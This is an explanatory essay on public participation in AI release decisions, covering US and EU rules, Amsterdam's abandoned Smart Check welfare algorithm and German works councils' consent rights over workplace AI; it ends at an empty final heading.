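# Should the People an AI System Affects Help Decide Whether It Is Released?

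## Who decides on release now, and what a say in it would mean

Public participation in AI means giving people outside the organisations that build and run AI systems a part in decisions about those systems. Most of it concerns how a system behaves. For example, a developer (the organisation that builds a system) may ask the public which values a chatbot should follow, and a city may ask residents how an automated service should treat them. Far less of it concerns the go/no-go decision, which is whether to release, delay, restrict, withdraw or abandon a system.

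Suppose a doctors' surgery plans to have an AI system answer its telephone instead of a receptionist. The surgery could ask patients which languages the system should offer, how formal it should sound and how many questions it may ask before a caller reaches a person. The answers might well improve the system, but patients who would rather keep the receptionist would have no chance to say so. The surgery could still truthfully report that it had consulted its patients.

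The two questions sometimes overlap. If patients insist that every call reach a human within ten seconds, they are in effect rejecting the purchase. But their demand has that effect only if the surgery treats it as binding, which it rarely has to do.

### The forms a release decision takes

There are usually more options than releasing a system or not. In a full release, all its intended users get the system at once. In a staged release, the surgery might route a twentieth of its calls to the system, then a quarter, then all of them, stopping if something goes wrong. Restricted access limits who may use a system or for what, so the surgery might let it handle only repeat prescriptions. A pilot is a trial of limited size with an end date, after which someone is supposed to decide what happens next. Withdrawal takes a system out of use after release.

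Asking people would mean something different for each form. A staged release breaks one large decision into several small ones, none of which looks important enough to consult anybody about. A pilot puts the question off while the system is already affecting people and can send a caller to the wrong clinic, just as it could after a full release. By the time withdrawal comes up, patients have experience of the system and can give their best-informed answer, but the surgery has already spent the money and may have let the receptionist go.

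### Who makes the decision

Management at an AI company decides whether to release a system, subject to applicable law and any safety framework the company has adopted. Governments have begun to take some part in decisions about the most advanced systems. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported on a new US process that could influence how companies develop these systems and how people use them. Many details of the process remain confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to know what the decision-makers considered.

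Release often involves two decisions. The developer puts a system on the market, and then a deployer, an organisation such as a city, an employer or a hospital, chooses to use it. Patients at a doctor's surgery, for example, could conceivably influence the surgery, but they have no dealings with the firm that sold it the system.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) sets out who decides in US federal agencies. Its rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning a system whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must write an impact assessment. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the system comments on the assessment, and the official who will accept the risk receives the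 comments and signs. The agency need not involve anyone from outside. It must place the authority to sign at the "lowest appropriate level", and the memorandum encourages it to choose an official who answers for the results of the programme. This has the advantage that the official cannot easily blame someone else, but the same official may have good reasons of their own to want the system running.

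### Whose interests are at stake

When an agency uses software to help sort job applications, the agency is the deployer, and the personnel specialist who operates the software is the user. The applicants are decision subjects, because the system helps make a decision about them, though they never use it themselves. Affected persons are a wider group, made up of anyone whose interests the system affects. Here they also include the new recruit's future colleagues and the people who depend on the agency's work.

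The specialist, facing a thousand applications, may welcome software that cuts them to fifty in a morning. An applicant with an unusual career, whom the software ranks 600th, loses a chance at the job and probably never finds out why. The agency fills its posts sooner and may not notice the loss, because it never meets the applicants it didn't interview. Applicants also have conflicting interests, since every place one of them loses in the ranking goes to another. The public gains if the software picks better staff.

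So users' approval is weak evidence for release when the users are not the people the decisions are about. A developer could test the software with specialists for a year, respond to every complaint and still learn nothing about wrongful rejections.

### Degrees of power

Planners have ranked forms of participation by the power they confer at least since Sherry Arnstein published her ladder of citizen participation in 1969. For release decisions the useful steps, from weakest to strongest, are these:

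1. Being informed. The deployer tells people that a system is coming and what it will do. They can complain or go to a newspaper, but nobody has asked them anything.
2. Being consulted. The decider asks for views, by survey or public hearing for example, and may then disregard them without explanation.
3. Giving formal advice that the decider must answer. The decider can still overrule the advice but has to give reasons, and written reasons leave a record that a council, a court or a journalist can use later.
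4. Helping to set the release threshold, a measured result, fixed in advance, that the system must reach. Applicants' representatives might help decide how many qualified people the sorting software may wrongly reject. They would be settling what counts as good enough before anyone knows how the software scores. How much this is worth depends on whether a failed test really stops the release.
5. Voting. Affected people hold seats on the body that decides. Two seats out of nine can lose every time, so the share of votes matters as much as having one.
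6. Holding a veto. The system cannot go ahead without their consent, as with some technology that German employers must clear with their works councils. A veto can block a system but cannot bring one about, which is little help to people who would have benefited from it.

Consultation and formal advice give people an advisory say. They have a right to be heard before the decision, but the decider may overrule them. A binding say is a vote or veto that can block the release, either by law or under the organisation's own rules.

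Real arrangements mix these. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) describes two American cities that set up bodies to examine surveillance technology. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, which grew out of protests against a planned mass-surveillance system, advises the city on tools such as facial recognition and number-plate readers. At least six of its nine members must be residents. In Seattle, a city department needs the City Council's approval before it acquires surveillance technology, and a working group of seven assesses the effects of each request on privacy and civil liberties. At least five of the seven must represent organisations that serve or protect communities with a history of disproportionate surveillance. The people closest to the harm therefore only advise, but they still have more say than most affected people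 have anywhere, because their advice goes to elected councillors who can refuse the purchase and do not work for the department that wants it. The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe, whose work Kaminski and Malgieri draw on, has argued for going further and giving communities a veto over algorithms in criminal justice.

### What developers do in practice

The best recent figures on who gets consulted come from Kallina, Bohné and Singh's *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025). The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, UN bodies and campaign groups, to find out why they recommend involving outsiders. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Most of the survey questions were about one system the respondent had worked on, which helps separate answers about what happened from answers about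 what should happen.

Of those surveyed, 58% had involved the system's typical end users and 23% had involved domain experts. While 32% said their system affected people who do not use it, only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. So among respondents who said their system affected non-users, at least about two thirds had not involved them. Among those who said it affected the general public, at least about six in seven had not involved the public. Kallina and colleagues also found that practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it.

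The most common reason respondents gave for involving stakeholders was to understand their needs (58%), while 11% wanted to give agency to the people the system affects. Yet 26 of the 29 organisations behind the guidance had recommended involvement partly to shift decision power. When asked who decides how far involvement goes, respondents most often named the developer team (44%), followed by senior executives and the legal team (35% each).

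These numbers are rough. Most respondents came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the researchers could not filter directly for AI practitioners there. The interviewees had volunteered and probably cared more about participation than their colleagues do, so the interviews may make the industry look better than it is. The survey also counted any involvement during development, which is much less than a say in release. The interviews give better evidence on that narrower question. Nearly all ten interviewees said that management, their own or a client's, had set the system's purpose. Three mentioned using outside views to check whether that purpose was worth pursuing. Most outside involvement came after there was a prototype to show, when people could still change the interface but had little chance of changing the decision to build.

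One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Critics call this participation-washing, which means consulting people for show when they have no real chance of changing the outcome. It can happen without bad faith. Kaminski and Malgieri worry that American police advisory boards, which mostly can only advise and are short of money, may be just for show. They cite a national study in which Julian Clark and Barry Friedman came to doubt that many of the boards are useful.

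A decider can listen carefully to the people consulted and still have good reasons to release the system, so overruling them does not prove that the consultation was a sham. Better evidence is whether the consultation finished before the decider signed the contract, whether the people consulted could answer "don't release it", and whether the person with authority to stop the system saw what they said and replied. If none of these is true, it seems fair to conclude that the consultation could never have changed the decision.

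### What the law requires

General law on AI does little to change this. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 has governed federal agencies' own use of AI, outside national security systems, since 3 April 2025. The last of its seven minimum practices for high-impact AI requires agencies to give end users and the public an option to submit feedback, "where appropriate", and to use that feedback to inform their decisions. Agencies largely decide how to do this. The recommended methods include public hearings, watching people use the system and handing out a comment sheet. An agency need not reply to feedback, and it may deploy the system even if everyone who comments objects. The Office also states in a footnote that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so an applicant who was not consulted cannot rely on it in court.

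Under the memorandum, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place, and they must discontinue any high-impact use that falls short. But small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them, and these pilots need to offer participants a chance to opt out only "when possible". The same officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, with written reasons and a public summary.

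An agency can also decide that a use is not high-impact, which could affect the job applicants discussed earlier. M-25-21 presumes that screening before employment is high-impact when the software's output is a principal basis for the decision. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office has advised that AI which merely supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category that needs closer risk management. An agency that follows this advice has no duty under M-25-21 to hear from applicants, and applicants have no part in the classification. Agencies have reclassified uses outside hiring too. When FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the April deadline, some had complied, others had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed it.

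The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, will require public bodies, private providers of public services and certain banks and insurers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, recounts that the European Commission left this duty out of its original proposal, that the Parliament added it and that member states then contested it. The final text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, requires deployers to identify the groups a system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints, but it does not require deployers to consult those groups. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closest to a consultation clause, with the wording that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected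 groups where appropriate. Deployers must notify a regulator of the assessment's results, but Article 27 does not require them to wait for permission.

Even this duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027. Public authorities whose systems are already running by then have until 2 August 2030 to make them comply with the Act. The regulation also lets deployers reuse parts of the impact assessment they already make under data protection law, but it adds no duty to consult.

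The European duty to ask people is currently part of that older assessment. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, organisations planning certain high-risk uses of personal data must "seek the views of data subjects or their representatives". Kaminski and Malgieri call this duty significant on paper, but they point out that official guidelines suggest a simple survey could be enough and that regulators do not oversee every assessment. So neither M-25-21 nor the AI Act gives affected people any power over the outcome, and data protection law adds only a right to be asked.

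### The main objections to a stronger say

Those who decide on release have practical reasons for keeping the decision to themselves, whatever moral claim affected people have to a say. They can object that people without technical training may misjudge both the risks of a system and the risks of going without it. They can also object that a proper consultation takes months, during which a useful system sits idle or a competitor releases its own. A third objection is that a handful of people cannot speak for everyone a system affects, and that whoever picks them may, as Kaminski and Malgieri warn, wrongly assume that one member of a group speaks for the whole group.

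## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm: advice to stop, and a pilot that went ahead

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam built an algorithm, Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), to flag welfare applications that needed investigating. The city presented it to an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who told the city to stop. The city ran a live pilot anyway and then abandoned the system. Journalists later obtained the models and had the city run tests on its data, so outsiders can compare the advice with what happened.

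When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. The applicant may also wait longer for the money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser at the city, supplied for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and that up to 125 residents would avoid debt collection, since people who receive too much benefit have to pay it back.

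Applicants therefore stood to gain from a system that worked, but they also had a recent reason to fear a faulty one. In a national scandal over childcare benefits, the Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to build risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, the year Amsterdam first presented Smart Check to the applicants' representatives.

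### How Smart Check worked

The city both developed and deployed Smart Check, so a single organisation could have stopped it at any stage. Smart Check used 15 data points about each applicant, such as earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic background.

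The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each data point, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. Any application that scored above 0.56 was labeled "investigation-worthy". The city's entry for the system in the Dutch government's online Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes the next steps. An enforcement employee checked whether the application merited investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated, and a third, in the department that pays benefits, decided the claim. No one could be denied benefits because of the label alone, but it made an intrusive investigation more likely.

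The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect some group, the model could learn to do the same. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies another weakness in the training data, which had a far higher share of suspect cases than the population the model would assess. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

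### What the Participation Council advised

The Participation Council (Participatieraad), a group of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on work and income but had no binding say. In late 2021 the Smart Check team gave its members a detailed presentation on the algorithm's purpose, the data it used and the bias analysis, and answered their questions. Two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the members advised the city to stop.

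Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, lists three grounds for the members' advice. First, they argued that it was discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth, among other variables, as a sign of possible fraud. Second, they considered it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data to catch a few irregular applications, and put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. The city's own figures imply a similar share, since caseworkers flagged about 7% of applications and most investigations found nothing. Third, they objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. They concluded that Smart Check would harm fundamental rights and add little value.

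Other bodies had reviewed and approved the project, including the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. The Participation Council, the only reviewer that represented decision subjects, was also the only one to oppose it.

The development team responded by reducing the number of variables, removing age and others that might introduce bias, and taking more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. The team continued the project, and the Participation Council withdrew from it. Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, doubted that the council's members would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" among them about the benefit system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, partly confirmed this, telling the journalists, "We distrusted it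 from the start."

### Choosing a measure of fairness

To test for bias, the city had to decide what counted as unfair. It chose to compare groups by their false positive share, the percentage of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. In one set of results for the original model, this share was 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch applicants, so by this measure the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants.

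The false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly, gives the opposite result. In the same results it was 33% for non-Dutch applicants and 40% for Dutch ones, so flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. A model generally cannot treat groups equally on both measures when they differ in how often their applications contain errors. The city preferred the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about which harm matters most, and applicants are at least as well placed as data scientists to make that judgement.

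The team first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, in May 2022, were worse than the caseworkers'. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team also measured the caseworkers' errors, which cities rarely do, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

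The team then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among applications that had not deserved it, the team did the reverse. This weakened the association in the data between a foreign background and errors. When the retrained model was run on the old applications, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities nearly vanished, and in internal tests the model's accuracy was 20% above the caseworkers'.

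The team corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city had not checked for this.

### What the pilot found

The pilot ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Openresearch.amsterdam dates it from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old first screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Perhaps the city began with both in April and relied on the model alone from June. In any case, the city lacked this comparison, the most useful one, for much of the pilot and could only compare the results with earlier figures for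 the old method.

The groups that bore more of the wrongful flags changed from stage to stage:

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, old method | Dutch nationals | Women |
| Original model, 2022 test | Non-Dutch (30% more likely) | Men (14% more likely) |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Western and non-Western almost equal | No correction made |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals | Women (22% more likely) |

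The model also failed at its main task. It was meant to reduce the number of investigations but led to more, and it was hardly better than the old method at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the 0.56 cut-off was too low, given how many suspect cases the training data contained. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off, but the reversal in bias is harder to explain.

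The city gives a more favorable account on Openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings, because more investigations with the same success rate must produce more false positives. Suppose caseworkers used to send 100 applications to investigators and 45 warranted it, so that 55 people faced a needless investigation. If the model sends 130 and the same 45% warrant it, about 72 people face a needless investigation. The city may have used a different baseline, but it gives no figures on its page.

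The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 9% of the men and 11% of the women. Women would then be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide nearly one time in five. If the shares were 27% and 33%, the relative gap would be the same, but chance would produce one that wide only about one time in a hundred. These numbers are invented, and Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the real ones. So the journalists could correctly report that the model wrongly flagged women more often, while the city could still be unsure whether that would continue.

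The journalists' account of performance is more convincing. They published their method and data, and the city ran their tests itself because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The journalists therefore had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. But an error in those numbers would be unlikely to make the city's project look worse than it was. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the city's pre-pilot claims that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally.

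### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences who had been reviewing the city's AI systems, advised the city to give up Smart Check. He argued that the algorithm would always risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify the risk. In an earlier letter, he had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave some groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off, and that the city would struggle to detect this.

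Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (member of the city's executive) for social affairs, told the elected city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The stated reason was that the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

The standard of certainty was very strict, because no finite test can prove that a model will never discriminate. The caseworkers would have failed that standard too. Amsterdam's court of audit had just urged the executive to discuss with the city council how much certainty about bias to aim for. The executive agreed to do so in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter of 10 October that did not mention Smart Check. If the city had set a release threshold before the pilot, such as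 a maximum gap in wrongful flags, everyone would have known what result would end the project.

The final evaluation went to a committee of the city council in February 2024. Openresearch.amsterdam gives the date as February 2023, but this must be an error, because the pilot had not yet begun and the city completed the evaluation at the end of that year. The parties GroenLinks and D66 asked for a technical session, which took place in March. On 17 April the city council agreed with the alderman's decision. The year must be 2024, because the project page, Goelzer's *Slimme Check* (2024), appeared that July and describes the vote. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to the autumn of 2024, but the organisation's technical account dates the city's announcement of the end to late November 2023.

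The Participation Council, which had advised against Smart Check, no longer existed when elected politicians took the final vote on the system, so it could not comment. The executive proposed abolishing the council on 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the alderman's announcement, and the city council agreed on 24 January 2024. The decree, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. The city promised a new arrangement and said it would meanwhile consult organisations that represent benefit recipients. The decree does not connect the abolition with Smart Check.

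### Whether the advice was sound

The pilot confirmed the members' expectation that Smart Check would add little of value. They had also feared discrimination, and the pilot found unequal error rates, but they had not foreseen how the bias would arise. They thought the risk came from variables such as year of birth, yet the bias came back even though the city had removed that variable. It fell on women and Dutch nationals, whereas the childcare scandal had mainly hurt migrant families.

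Other parts of the advice were objections of principle that no pilot could settle. If it is wrong to investigate people because others of the same age have made more mistakes, it remains wrong when the model is accurate. Low error rates also could not answer the members' complaint about democratic control, and the city's conduct supported that complaint. Officials told the elected city council about the project only in March 2023, the month they planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member from the Green Party, felt that the city should have given councillors a vote instead of just informing them.

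The proportionality objection involved both kinds of claim. Whether an intrusion is worth it depends partly on how many errors it finds and partly on how much privacy a person should have to give up to find them, and a pilot can measure only the number of errors. A pilot that halved needless investigations would have weakened the objection, though some members might reasonably have maintained it.

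The objection in principle has continued since the project ended. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and urged public bodies to stop using them immediately (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that examines such systems for government ministries, would allow them for welfare under strict conditions. A pilot's results matter a great deal to someone who accepts that position, but hardly at all to someone who agrees with Amnesty.

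The city put the cost of the whole project at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and much of this came after the Participation Council's advice to stop. Van der Vliet was not surprised by the result, and told the journalists that a discriminatory computer system was one of the things the members had wanted to avoid. The bodies that approved the project had not prevented a discriminatory system. These facts make it look as though the council foresaw the outcome and the pilot wasted time and money.

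But the members had distrusted the idea from the start. If de Koning was right that they would have rejected any version, the city could not use their objection to tell a good version from a bad one. A good version would have spared some applicants a home visit, and a veto would have prevented that. De Koning is not a neutral source, since the members opposed his project. Members can also reasonably reject every version on principle, but their opposition is then little evidence of how well a particular model will perform.

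The advice had not persuaded the city to stop in a year and a half, but the pilot supplied evidence that the advice lacked. Before the pilot, the reweighted model looked fair and more accurate than staff. Afterwards, the alderman felt unable to defend the system, and Bodaar, who had wanted to build it, told the journalists that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

Yet the city could probably have learned most of this without exposing applicants to the model. It had already tested the original version on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It could have tested the reweighted version the same way on new applications, while caseworkers went on deciding whom to investigate. Having staff examine extra cases would have cost money, but it would have given the city the comparison with the old method that the pilot lacked. Hilde Weerts, a researcher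 quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred. That may be true of the full effects on people's lives, but this kind of test would have shown the unequal error rates that ended Smart Check.

Stopping also left applicants with an unfair system, because the city went back to caseworkers, whose errors its own analysis had found to fall more on women and Dutch nationals. The city has postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, described the stop as "a bit like no decision" for this reason. Van der Vliet agreed that the old method was discriminatory and said the members had always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs and its distrust of claimants, and de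 Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. They could not put any of this on the agenda because they had a say only in whether Smart Check should go ahead.

### Design advice accepted, conclusion set aside

The city's handling of the advice differs from typical participation-washing. Its staff explained the system at length, the members were free to reject it, and their comments changed the model. On its project page, the city credits them with a "crucial role" in the development phase. But they had asked the city to stop, and it treated their reasons for stopping as suggestions for improving the system.

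A development team can easily do this in good faith. It can delete a variable in an afternoon, whereas only someone more senior can cancel the project. If the members object to the use of age and the team removes it, the team may feel that it has dealt with the objection. Removing age did largely resolve that one objection, but removing variables did nothing about the complaint over democratic control, and little about the complaint that the city was processing everyone's data to find a few irregular claims.

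The changes may even have made it easier for the city to go ahead, since it could present a model with fewer sensitive variables and a record of consultation. Neither Openresearch.amsterdam nor Pulitzer Center mentions a written reply from the city to the recommendation to stop. If the city had been required to answer each ground for the recommendation separately, the alderman would have had to explain in spring 2022, a year before the city council heard of the project, why the expected benefits outweighed the objections that no change to the model could remove.

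## German works councils: consent to AI at work

Employees in Germany can elect a works council (Betriebsrat) to represent them in dealings with management. Where one exists, the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance, whereas Amsterdam was free to overrule its benefit recipients' advice. Most AI software can record who used it and when, so employees with a works council have a binding say over much of the AI they work with. The rule dates from 1972, and courts, employers and unions have argued about its scope ever since.

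Staff can elect a council in any establishment with at least five permanent employees, but nobody has to call an election, and most small firms have no council. Only 7% of establishments have one, according to *Arbeitgeber*, a news report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung of 2 September 2026. These establishments are mainly large, so councils still represent about a third of private-sector employees, down from half in 1996. The figures come from the German Economic Institute, which is close to employers.

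### Which systems need consent

Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act covers technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long held that the rule applies to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. It can therefore cover an office assistant that a company buys to save time, which a literal reading would leave out. On the court's reading, the rule covers nearly all IT systems, as the consultancy PwC's *Koalitionspaket Juli 2026* (2026) points out.

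This right does not allow the council to refuse a system on the grounds that it gives poor answers or will replace staff. When a company plans large-scale redundancies, other parts of the Act require it to negotiate and can force it to pay compensation, but they do not let the council prevent the job losses. In practice the council may be able to bargain more widely, since an employer that needs its agreement on the rules for usage records might offer retraining in return.

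### From first notice to court order

Suppose an insurer with 600 employees wants an AI assistant that drafts replies to customers' claims and stores everything its staff type into it.

Management must first inform the works council during planning and discuss the likely effects on staff early enough to take its members' suggestions into account. Since 2021 the Act has expressly mentioned AI in this requirement. At this stage the council can only advise.

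The council's members may want an outside expert to explain what the assistant records. A council can call one in at the employer's expense, but it normally has to show that it needs one. Since 2021 the law has presumed this need whenever a council has to assess AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the person and the fee.

The insurer and the council then negotiate. If they succeed, they sign a works agreement, which binds the employer and applies directly to the employees it covers. In return for the council's consent, the insurer might promise to keep what staff type for only 30 days and never to use it in appraisals.

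If talks fail, either side can go to a conciliation board (Einigungsstelle). Employer and council each appoint the same number of members and agree on a neutral chair. If they cannot agree, a labour court appoints the chair. The chair abstains from the first vote but takes part in a second if the first produces no majority. The chair and the employer's members can therefore approve the assistant against the council's wishes. The chair can also side with the council, or persuade both sides to accept conditions that neither had proposed. The board's decision replaces an agreement between employer and council, and a court can set it aside if the board has exceeded its discretion.

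So the council can make the employer wait and justify the system to an outsider who has the deciding vote, but it does not have an absolute veto.

If the insurer switches the assistant on without an agreement or a board decision, the council can ask a labour court to order the insurer to stop using it, in urgent proceedings if necessary. This makes the right binding, because an employer that ignores the procedure can lose the use of a system it has already paid for.

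### ChatGPT through private accounts

An employer in Hamburg stayed outside the rule because it did not control the tool. It encouraged staff to use ChatGPT and similar systems and published guidelines on its intranet, but it did not install the software. Employees used ChatGPT in a web browser through private accounts and paid any costs themselves. They had to label work produced with its help. The corporate group's works council, which had not consented, asked the Hamburg Labour Court for an urgent order to stop the use of ChatGPT and remove the guidelines.

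The court refused on 16 January 2024. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, might record what employees typed, but their employer could not see those records or learn from the system who had used it, when or for what. The system therefore did not allow the employer to monitor anyone. The browser kept data on the sites employees visited, but the council had already agreed to rules on browsers. Managers could see from the labels which employees had used AI, but employees supplied that information themselves, so no technical device had collected it.

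The council also relied on its right to a say in rules on workplace conduct. The court treated the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, which an employer may issue without the council's consent.

If the company had bought business accounts and been able to inspect their usage records, the council would probably have had a right to consent. The result is awkward because the employer avoided negotiation through an arrangement that gave it little control over where its information went and left staff to pay for their own accounts. Employees did keep their prompts private from their managers, which is the interest section 87(1) no. 6 protects. But they may also have wanted a say on cost, or on what happens when ChatGPT makes a mistake in their work, and under the court's reasoning they had none.

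A first-instance court made this decision in urgent proceedings, and it does not bind other courts. A later case about a simpler technology went further in the employees' favour. In July 2024 the Federal Labour Court held that headsets through which managers could listen to shop staff talking needed a works council's consent, even though nobody recorded the conversations. The store's own works council still lost, because the right to consent belonged to the company-wide council. AI tools that a company introduces at all its branches at once could raise the same problem, since the employees of one branch may have to rely on representatives who have never worked there.

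### What happens in practice

The most detailed figures come from two telephone surveys by the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research institute in Berlin. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports on 385 establishments with works councils in 2024 and 440 in 2025, including 160 that took part in both years. The researchers interviewed a manager at every establishment and a council representative at 224 of them in 2024 and 233 in 2025. They excluded establishments with fewer than 50 employees and concentrated on industries with more potential for AI, so their results do not describe the whole German economy.

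| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Establishments with AI in regular use | 50% | 62% |
| Councils that get enough information on AI from management | 25% | 37% |
| Councils that get enough advice on AI from outside experts | 47% | 33% |
| Councils that had used the legal right to an expert on AI | 16% | 17% |
| Establishments with a works agreement specifically on AI | 2% | 13% |
| Managers who see high acceptance of AI among staff | 15% | 25% |
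| Councils that see high acceptance of AI among staff | 28% | 40% |

In 2025, 53% of councils said management always or regularly involved them when introducing new technology. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack call this the cooperative world of co-determination, the German term for employees' legal share in company decisions. In the rest, which they call conflictual, councils repeatedly have to fight for rights the law already gives them. Councils and management there argue over how long pilot projects should last, whether to bring in outside experts, and how far management may use data to check performance.

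The label "conflictual" may be a little too strong to apply to all of that half. In 2025, 29% of councils said management sometimes involved them, and only 18% said it rarely or never did. Still, almost half of the councils did not regularly take part in introductions, despite having one of the strongest legal rights that any affected group holds over AI. Fewer took part in planning (35% according to the paper's text, 40% according to its chart). Companies decide during planning whether they want a system at all, so many councils may become involved only when the conditions are all that is left to decide.

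In 2025, only 37% of councils in establishments that use AI thought they had enough expertise themselves. More councils were getting outside advice than a year earlier, but fewer found it sufficient, perhaps because they now had particular systems to judge and needed more specific help. The share of councils reporting a dispute with managers over what counts as AI also rose, from 22% to 28%. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suspect one reason is that the employer pays for a council's expert only if the system is AI.

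Managers' and council representatives' estimates of AI acceptance both rose, and the representatives' estimates were higher. This is evidence against the idea that councils are generally hostile to the technology. The 2024 survey also found that employees were more accepting where management involved them and their council. Involvement may increase acceptance, or managers may be more willing to consult about systems that nobody objects to.

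The number of establishments with an agreement specifically on AI rose from 4 to 31. Among the 160 that took part in both years, it rose from 2 to 12, so the change in the sample does not explain the increase. Such agreements can permit some uses of AI and forbid others. Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern* describes how IG Metall, Germany's largest industrial union, introduced AI among its own staff of about 2,500. Employees first tried it out within set limits, and the trials led to binding agreements that are meant to encourage more use but rule it out in some cases.

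At GEA, an engineering company, agreement took longer to reach. According to I.M.U.'s *Leitbild digitale Transformation* (2026), a case study from a union-linked research institute, the two sides began with mismatched expectations and grew frustrated with each other. They eventually agreed on joint principles for digital change and AI, and a works agreement made those principles binding for employees in Germany. Both examples come from sources or organisations that favour co-determination, so they illustrate what it can achieve but are weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

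### Does a binding say cause delay?

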